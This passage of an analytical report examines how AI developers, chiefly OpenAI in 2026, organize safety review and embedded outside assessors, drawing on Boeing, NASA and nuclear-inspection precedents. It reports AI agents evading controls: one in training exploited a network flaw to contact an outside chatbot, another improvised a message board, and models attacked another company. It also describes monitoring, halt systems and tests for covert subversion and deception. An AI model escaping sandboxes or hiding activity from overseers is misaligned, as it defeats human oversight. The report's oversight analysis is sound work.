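In July 2026, OpenAI reorganized its safety teams along the lines of the argument for embedding reviewers. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Wired's Zeff, who broke the story, also reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

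Chen gave two reasons. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also said safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The new structure only partly fits the embedded model. OpenAI's product teams report to co-founder Greg Brockman, so product leaders don't manage the people who check their products. But the research division has its own reasons to hurry, and safety staff now answer to someone who is also responsible for research. That matters most for decisions about a model itself, such as whether to keep training it.

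Zeff's report didn't give Heidecke's reasons for leaving. Gizmodo, remarking on the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership, suggested that an immature industry may still be working out where safety checks belong. It also said the company might be cutting back safety procedures to ship faster, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of this.

OpenAI had a long record of reorganizing its safety teams by then. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI smarter than humans, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" became the best-known criticism of the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) took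 its headline from it.

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, the team's economists moved under the company's chief economist and the rest of the group joined other teams. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and reassigned its members, according to Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026). That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and announced his departure in the same week as Heidecke.

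OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI reassigned the team's first head in July 2024, and the second moved to another job in the spring of 2025. The company then told Obsolete that several teams were sharing the preparedness work. In February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

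OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told The Next Web, which published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, specialists in each risk work within existing teams, so the dispute is partly about whether that counts as disbanding the team.

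### Critics and defenders of the merger

Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* said that a safety team inside research finds it harder to delay or stop a launch than one with its own reporting line. A newsletter post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, argued that because Glaese answers to Chen, the merger moved safety staff further from decisions about the pace of releases. Chen said that it moved them closer. To settle this, an outsider would need to know when safety staff join a project and how often the plan changes because of them.

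The merger probably took away less independence than the critics imply, because the older teams didn't have much. Obsolete cites Fortune's reporting that Superalignment never received the computing power it was promised. A former senior employee told the newsletter that the first head of preparedness was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power. These teams had their own names and leaders, but the company's executives controlled their resources and could dissolve them, so they were not very independent when judged by the five questions asked earlier.

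One advantage of a named team is that people can hold it responsible. The Next Web pointed out that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could once point to a particular team as the owner of a decision about catastrophic risk, which is harder when the decision belongs to several senior people in different teams. But the site also gave the best argument for splitting up the work. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on what they find.

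Later disputes go beyond whom reviewers report to. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the fall of 2026 and called for AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson objected that OpenAI's habit of finding problems through use and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures." Embedded reviewers are well placed to help a team learn from its failures, but that is little comfort if a single failure could be catastrophic.

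OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny having exceeded the mandates of their jobs. They told the company's oversight committees that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that "the people closest to the risks" must be able to work openly with each other and with outside experts. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the case shows a weakness of relying on insiders, whose value lies in access that their employer can quickly revoke.

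A company can still pause or cancel work when the same person leads research and safety. Defenders can point to OpenAI, which in August, after the merger, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Glaese told reporters that the company had set requirements for safe development that varied with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in alignment tests.

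The August pause is weaker evidence than it looks. It came within weeks of the public disclosure that OpenAI's models had attacked another company, when continuing as before would have been embarrassing. OpenAI also didn't say who decided to pause. Its executives already had final authority before the merger, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let them reject the recommendations of its safety advisory group. A pause over a problem that nobody outside the company knew about would be stronger evidence.

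### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

The strongest evidence against embedding comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' own engineers to check designs, because it has too few experts to check everything itself. Boeing paid its engineers who did this work, but for many years the FAA appointed them individually and dealt with them directly. In 2009 Boeing joined a system called Organization Designation Authorization, which let it choose and manage these engineers itself, so an engineer could approve a design on the FAA's behalf while answering to a Boeing manager.

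Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this system. The airplane's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without pilot input and relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

In November 2016, while still seeking certification for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who did approval work for the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how many people approved something they shouldn't have. Still, it is a bad result for a system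 that depends on employees being willing to say no to their own company.

The committee also found cases in which the Boeing employees who represented the FAA failed to represent its interests. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. One of the FAA's representatives agreed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this but didn't tell the FAA.

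In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation regulators, also reported signs of undue pressure on these employees. It recommended that they be free to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. The review also found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess it properly.

That last finding complicates the lesson, because the FAA was outside Boeing, didn't depend on Boeing's managers for its pay and had the legal right to refuse the design. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had the formal authority, but Boeing had much of the real authority because it had better information. A regulator with no embedded representatives would have known even less, unless it had hired far more engineers.

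### Was embedding at fault, or the managers?

In its first big structural response, Boeing announced in September 2019 that engineers throughout the company would report up to the chief engineer instead of to the leaders of their business units. It also created a product safety organization, which took over responsibility for the approval program and for investigating complaints of undue pressure. Engineers could keep working on the same airplanes, but they would no longer report up to the leaders responsible for delivering them.

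The FAA also treated management as the problem. In August 2020 it proposed penalties of about $1.25 million, most of them over Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. It alleged that Boeing had let managers outside the approval program direct employees inside it, and that several of those managers had pressured the employees or interfered with their work. Later that year, Congress made such interference illegal and required the FAA to approve each new appointment to the program. Neither the FAA nor Congress abolished the program, and Boeing employees still approve designs for the FAA.

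Congress also ordered an independent review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. It also found that Boeing's restructuring of the approval program had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that some remained, particularly through salary decisions and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. The panel thought this could still affect how well employees did their approval work.

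The pressure didn't entirely stop, either. In September 2025, the FAA proposed further penalties for events between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the program had pressed someone inside it to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though that person had decided the airplane didn't meet the standards.

Most of this evidence suggests that the pressure came from managers. The employees who were afraid to report it feared people with power over their careers, and the panel found less room for retaliation after Boeing took some of that power away. The older system is a useful comparison because its engineers also worked at Boeing and drew Boeing salaries, but had a direct relationship with the FAA. There is no similar survey from before 2009, though, so nobody can say how much of the pressure came with the change.

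Pressure from managers doesn't explain every failure. The representative who agreed to play down MCAS in 2013 may not have been afraid of anyone. After years among Boeing engineers, that person may have seen extra certification work and pilot training as they did, as a cost to avoid. That would be capture, which a new reporting line does little to prevent. Those who kept quiet about the simulator session may not have felt any pressure either, since the committee noted that Boeing had no legal duty to report the result. Requiring them to pass on such results might have helped more than changing whom they reported to. OpenAI needed a similar rule in May 2026, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board.

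Safety staff at both Boeing and OpenAI now answer to a technical leader instead of the head of a product. This moved Boeing's staff away from the people with the deadline, but it moved OpenAI's closer to the people building the models, who have deadlines too. If OpenAI's research managers also set the safety staff's raises and decide whom to lay off, those staff are vulnerable in the same way as the Boeing employees the panel worried about.

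## The case for reviewers who work in the team but answer outside it

Boeing's approval engineers had the access they needed, but the managers who set their raises also wanted the airplanes delivered. The split model tries to remove this conflict of interest while keeping reviewers in the team. The refund agent's reviewer would still attend the team's planning meetings, but would report to an executive outside the product line or to another organization. NASA's revised technical authority works roughly this way.

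The idea is that people learn from their colleagues and worry about pleasing their employers. If that's right, an organization can choose a reviewer's colleagues and employer separately. NASA's earlier safety units show why an organization might want to separate the two, and why doing so is harder than it seems.

### NASA's safety units before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why the people responsible for checking shuttle safety hadn't caught the problem.

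Some of NASA's safety reviewers were outsiders on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. They were senior experts who served part-time, and NASA's managers couldn't easily pressure them. But a handful of people had to cover the whole agency, so they relied on NASA to tell them what deserved attention, and they didn't single out the booster seals.

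NASA's own safety and quality staff were much closer to the work, but they depended on the agency for their jobs, budget and authority. NASA cut their numbers while flying the shuttle more often. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, they answered to the director responsible for engineering the hardware. A separate panel on crew safety lapsed in 1981. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in the cold during a teleconference that included no safety representative.

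Vaughan concluded that the outside regulators' autonomy had cut them off from information, while the inside regulators' dependence had weakened their power to act. A regulator who needs the cooperation of the people under review tends to bargain with them instead of confronting them.

The inside staff weren't well informed either. In 1983 NASA narrowed the range of problems that its centers had to report to the shuttle program's central managers, so people working inside the agency might not hear about a damaged seal. Vaughan studied one agency and one accident, and she described a trade-off without proposing the split model as a solution. Her study is good evidence that both of the simpler arrangements can fail. It also suggests that changing a reviewer's employer won't help much if the team still decides what the reviewer sees.

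### Independent, involved, informed, informative

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people manage risk in complex systems, argued that a safety organization must be independent, involved, informed and informative. He made this argument in testimony to the Senate after the Columbia accident, and later in *How to Design a Safety Organization* (2006).

Independent reviewers can challenge managers' assumptions and have resources those managers can't take away. Involved reviewers take part in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers or deciding what counts as an anomaly, instead of appearing only at the final review. Informed reviewers have found out how people actually work, which may differ a good deal from the manual. Informative reviewers change how managers see the risks.

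Being involved in a team's decisions makes it harder for a reviewer to judge them independently. A reviewer who helps decide what counts as a failed refund then has a stake in that decision having been right. The split model keeps reviewers involved by seating them with the team and independent by employing them outside it, but it doesn't remove this conflict. Someone who recommended the card-only design during planning will still be reviewing their own advice at launch, whoever employs them. One remedy is NASA's rule for engineers with a double role, which brought in a second engineer to check them.

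### What the outside employer has to outbid

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, models how a reviewer can be tempted to hide evidence. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would rather keep from the owner, and can hide it but can't invent any. So the worker has a reason to offer the supervisor something, not necessarily money, for keeping quiet.

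As a simplified model, suppose that hiding a fault is worth *G* to the product team, and that the team can pass a fraction *k* of this to the reviewer through favors, such as an easier week, friendlier lunches or a future job. A self-interested reviewer reports the fault only if the outside employer makes reporting worth more than *k* × *G*. If hiding the fault keeps a $100,000 launch on schedule and *k* is 5 percent, reporting must be worth more than $5,000 to the reviewer, whether in pay, promotion or professional pride. If *k* is 30 percent, the threshold rises to $30,000.

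An embedded reviewer has a high *k* because the product manager controls their salary. The split model lowers *k*, but it can rise again as the reviewer and the team work together for years, which is an argument for limiting how long a reviewer stays with one team. Paying reviewers for each fault they report is safe in the model only because nobody can fake evidence. A real employer who did this would have to insist on failures that someone else could reproduce, but agents don't always fail the same way twice.

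### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors, generally at least two, at each operating nuclear power site. They spend their working days at the plant, where they visit the control room, watch maintenance and read records of equipment problems, but the NRC hires, pays and appraises them. The NRC began this arrangement in the late 1970s and extended it after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

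The NRC's long-standing regulations settle in advance much of what an AI company and an outside assessor have to negotiate. The plant's owner must give resident inspectors office space and, once they meet security and radiation protection requirements, immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Employees may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Owners also may not punish workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC.

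To prevent capture, the NRC has generally limited an inspector's posting to seven years, up from five before the late 1990s. Its managers also visit the sites, partly to check that inspectors remain objective. Seven years is long enough for inspectors to become friends with the people they inspect, but a nuclear plant takes a long time to learn, and each transfer loses some of that knowledge.

The NRC recovers most of its costs through fees, so the plants largely pay for their own inspectors. But a plant's owner can't choose its inspector, or cut the inspector's budget after an unwelcome finding. The source of the money seems to matter less than whether the payer can attach conditions to it.

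Resident inspectors can't shut down a reactor on their own authority. They report to the NRC, which can.

### The promise of employee-level access

Outside evaluators of AI models have usually had little time and limited access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often had days rather than weeks, and that many could only send a model questions and read its answers. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

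Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues for letting outsiders examine how a developer trains a model, as well as the finished product. Developers already look for training problems that make a model less useful, but they have less commercial reason to look for a model that pursues its own aims and hides them well. Even a developer that did look would have trouble proving that it had, because the evidence is too secret to publish. An outsider could inspect the evidence and report only the conclusion.

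The Hugging Face incident made the need for embedded reviewers more urgent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, since it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in being hired for this work, but its argument seems right, because a reviewer who arrives for the release can't inspect what a model did during training two months before.

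In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Such evaluators work inside the company but for an outside body, so this is a version of the split model.

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors ten days later. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. They would also ask whether staff had kept to the conditions in those cases. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

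Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings didn't affect decisions.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. METR measures what AI models can do and how well developers control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behavior. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

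| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
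| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication later |

"Embedded" describes quite different jobs here. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug and monitor training, which Mowshowitz likened to contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a good sign that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but it is awkward for a reviewer when the company it reviews has tried to buy it.

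*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's arrangement in unusual detail. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce or its staff, though it pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The assessors can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what it got.

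Transluce and Apollo Research can publish a good deal, with some large exceptions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which include those most like the ones that caused trouble in the summer. OpenAI can also ask Apollo for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Both groups can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the conditions of the work as essential to the deal.

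A further restriction, called attestation, covers what assessors learn in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a team ignored a warning. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of knowledge that makes working inside worthwhile.

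If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. So Transluce's staff report to Transluce, but all appeals end within OpenAI.

OpenAI's protocols also address conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter a great deal in such a small field. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the fall, was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, and many others could make the same move or the reverse.

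The assessors can report their findings, but none of them can stop a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, so Transluce has a route to someone with that authority. Assessors can also have influence through publicity. A METR report in November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But publicity works slowly, and its effects often come after the decision.

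### How far the access falls short

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the agreements don't provide it, as Transluce said when it announced the pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

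Allowing assessors only to interview approved people about agreed subjects seriously limits what they can find. They would have had to know to ask about the agent's improvised message board, which an assessor who could read staff messages at OpenAI in May might have come across by accident.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request statements from it about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

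OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that it started the program voluntarily. Giving assessors four months inside the company is also far better than giving them less than a week outside it. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and the questions they would investigate, but insisted that the program didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement said the program fulfilled its commitments under a White House accord but didn't mention the September 12 promise.

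In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was interpreting the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale's researchers thought the access offered was too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

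Chen's word "initial" may prove accurate, since OpenAI had described Apollo's work as having two stages. But the quarrel shows the purpose of the NRC's regulations. A plant owner who wants to keep an inspector out of a room has to challenge federal law, whereas Apollo has to persuade OpenAI, which can refuse. OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight because, it says, the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most capable models. That may be a good reason for the government to hire private assessors, but it doesn't obviously justify letting the developer set their terms.

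### Will anyone confide in the reviewer?

A team may stop talking freely once it knows that a colleague reports to someone outside it. This is probably the best argument against splitting a reviewer's loyalties, since reviewers who also report within the team have less of this problem.

OpenAI probably made this worse by firing Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which the press first reported on October 1. The company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The organization was apparently METR, and Korbak had been its technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

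The two sides disagree about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak and colleagues answered in their letter that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

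The letter explains the other two cases differently. Balesni had been working with outsiders on commitments across several companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

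Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also defended the dismissals in an internal memo. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

OpenAI can fire an employee who talks to METR, even though it can't fire METR's own staff. Even if all three dismissals were justified, a cautious engineer will now hesitate to answer an assessor's question. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its September pledge and not use their dismissal as a pretext for giving outside auditors less access. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI would give up very little by providing them. A nuclear worker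 knows that it is legal to talk to a resident inspector about a safety problem, and an OpenAI employee should be able to look up what they may tell an assessor.

### Two masters

A reviewer with two bosses can get conflicting instructions. The product manager may want help writing tests on the same day the safety office wants the reviewer to investigate wrong refunds. If the reviewer always sides with the product manager, the arrangement becomes the embedded model in practice, despite the second reporting line.

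The remedy is to decide in advance who sets the reviewer's priorities. METR's agreement with OpenAI does this within limits. METR chooses what to investigate, but the two organizations agreed beforehand on the training run. Apollo's dispute shows why such limits matter, since whoever defines the scope has considerable control over the conclusions, even if they never interfere with the work.

In an ordinary company, the outside boss would be a head of safety with perhaps a dozen reviewers in different teams. The head of safety sees each reviewer far less often than the product manager does, and may have to ask the product manager how the reviewer is getting on, which gives the product manager a say in the appraisal. Boeing's experience with salary decisions suggests that a company should be strict about preventing this, and base the appraisal on the reviewer's written findings and how those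 findings held up later.

### Cost

The split model needs reviewers who know enough to be useful to the team but spend much of their time not building anything. The NRC can keep two inspectors at a nuclear plant because the plant is very expensive and stays in one place. A company with thirty small agents can't give each its own reviewer. It could share one reviewer among several teams, or reserve the arrangement for agents that move money or can't undo their mistakes.

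Embedded assessment also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that somebody has to set up secure access and supervise the assessors, and that the people with the right experience may be too busy. They suggest appointing a single liaison and using standard terms to reduce negotiation. The assessors may also learn the developer's secrets. A short description of a training method can be very valuable to a competitor, and Apollo Research concedes that an assessor can't unlearn it.

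However, the delay to a release may be small. Evaluators who test a finished model hold up its launch until they finish. Apollo Research expects assessors who work alongside a training run to avoid this delay, because they do most of their work before the model is ready.

### Gradual capture

Four months is hardly long enough for the embedded assessors to be captured through friendship, but they also need OpenAI's goodwill to get back in. Transluce intends to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. An assessor with a harsh draft report and an unsigned follow-up agreement depends on the organization it is supposed to check, as Vaughan described. Short postings don't reduce this dependence and may increase it, because they have to be renewed more often.

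Limits on postings also don't protect the outside employer from pressure. In the fall of 2001, NRC staff worried about cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner objected, and the agency let it run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare the owner the cost had strongly influenced the delay. The agency had inspectors stationed at the plant throughout, and they were not paid or appraised by anyone there.

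Apollo's complaint in December is a small piece of evidence on the other side, because Apollo publicly criticized its host less than three weeks into a four-month stay, while still asking for more access.

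## How AI agents are approved now, at developers and at the firms that use them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published at least some of their steps for approving a model. Senior executives usually make the final decision, and most of the people who study the risks only advise them. At OpenAI, very few staff can refuse a release, and none of the outside assessors working inside the company can.

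These procedures are mainly for catastrophes. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The bodies described below won't review an agent for refunding the wrong customers. OpenAI's framework covers agents, including important ones that only its own staff use, but only when they substantially extend what the most capable systems can do. A routine agent built on a model that has already passed review may never reach these bodies, and the developers have published much less about who approves such agents.

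### OpenAI: a group that advises and a chief executive who decides

OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a danger threshold, it also examines a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

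The framework explicitly rules out a "filibuster" by the group. If its members can't decide, the executives can go ahead without them, so the group's signature isn't required and it has no veto.

The executives it advises also control nearly everything else it depends on. They choose its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but a member who challenges the executives knows that the same executives will fill the seats again within a year. The executives also decide how much money and staff the safety work gets. The framework doesn't specify who appraises the members. They hold other senior jobs at the company, so their raises presumably depend on their performance in those jobs.

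Group members who lose an argument have no formal appeal. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework gives the group no right to bring a case to either. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, but the chief executive doesn't violate it by approving a launch against the group's advice.

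The group does have the final say on two smaller matters: whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and whether to disclose a safety incident when people disagree, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The first power matters more than it may seem, because the easiest way for a team to avoid a review is to persuade everyone that it isn't necessary. Boeing's staff did roughly this when they described MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

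### Reviews before employees get the model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, EconoTimes reports.

The move from research to employee use is especially important for agents. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model that OpenAI's employees use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model tends to behave.

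The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, though "may" leaves open whether it will. The board's committee oversees the decisions. Neither news outlet reports who conducts the reviews or whether that person can block a model.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. In less clear-cut cases, a person still has to give the order and needs to know they are allowed to.

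In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they aren't yet a working requirement in the way a submarine's certification is.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. It matters who can reject a safety case. In British nuclear power, an outside regulator assesses the operator's case. At OpenAI, outside assessors can criticize a safety case, but the company decides whether to act on the criticism.

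### Who can change the rules?

The executives who decide on launches at OpenAI can also change the rules for launches. The advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the executives approve or reject them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two danger thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reached Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a model called Astra might reach that threshold in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and described stronger safeguards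 for releasing it.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that it had planned this change. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, and a rule written before anyone has seen the danger may well need changing. Still, the change would be more reassuring if someone other than the people waiting to launch had to agree to it.

The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary might also play this role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets European and Californian law, makes that board responsible for overseeing the most serious risks for EU purposes. It also has staff present important changes to the framework to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't specify whether the Irish directors can stop a release, or what happens if they disagree with OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

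### Anthropic: an officer, a board and a trust

Anthropic gives much of this work to one person, the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Under the versions in force in 2025, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether to deploy a model. They had to share the decision and their evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock.

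An officer who has to agree has more formal power than an advisory group. But Jared Kaplan, who took the job in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he knew the models about as well as anyone could but also had a stake in them.

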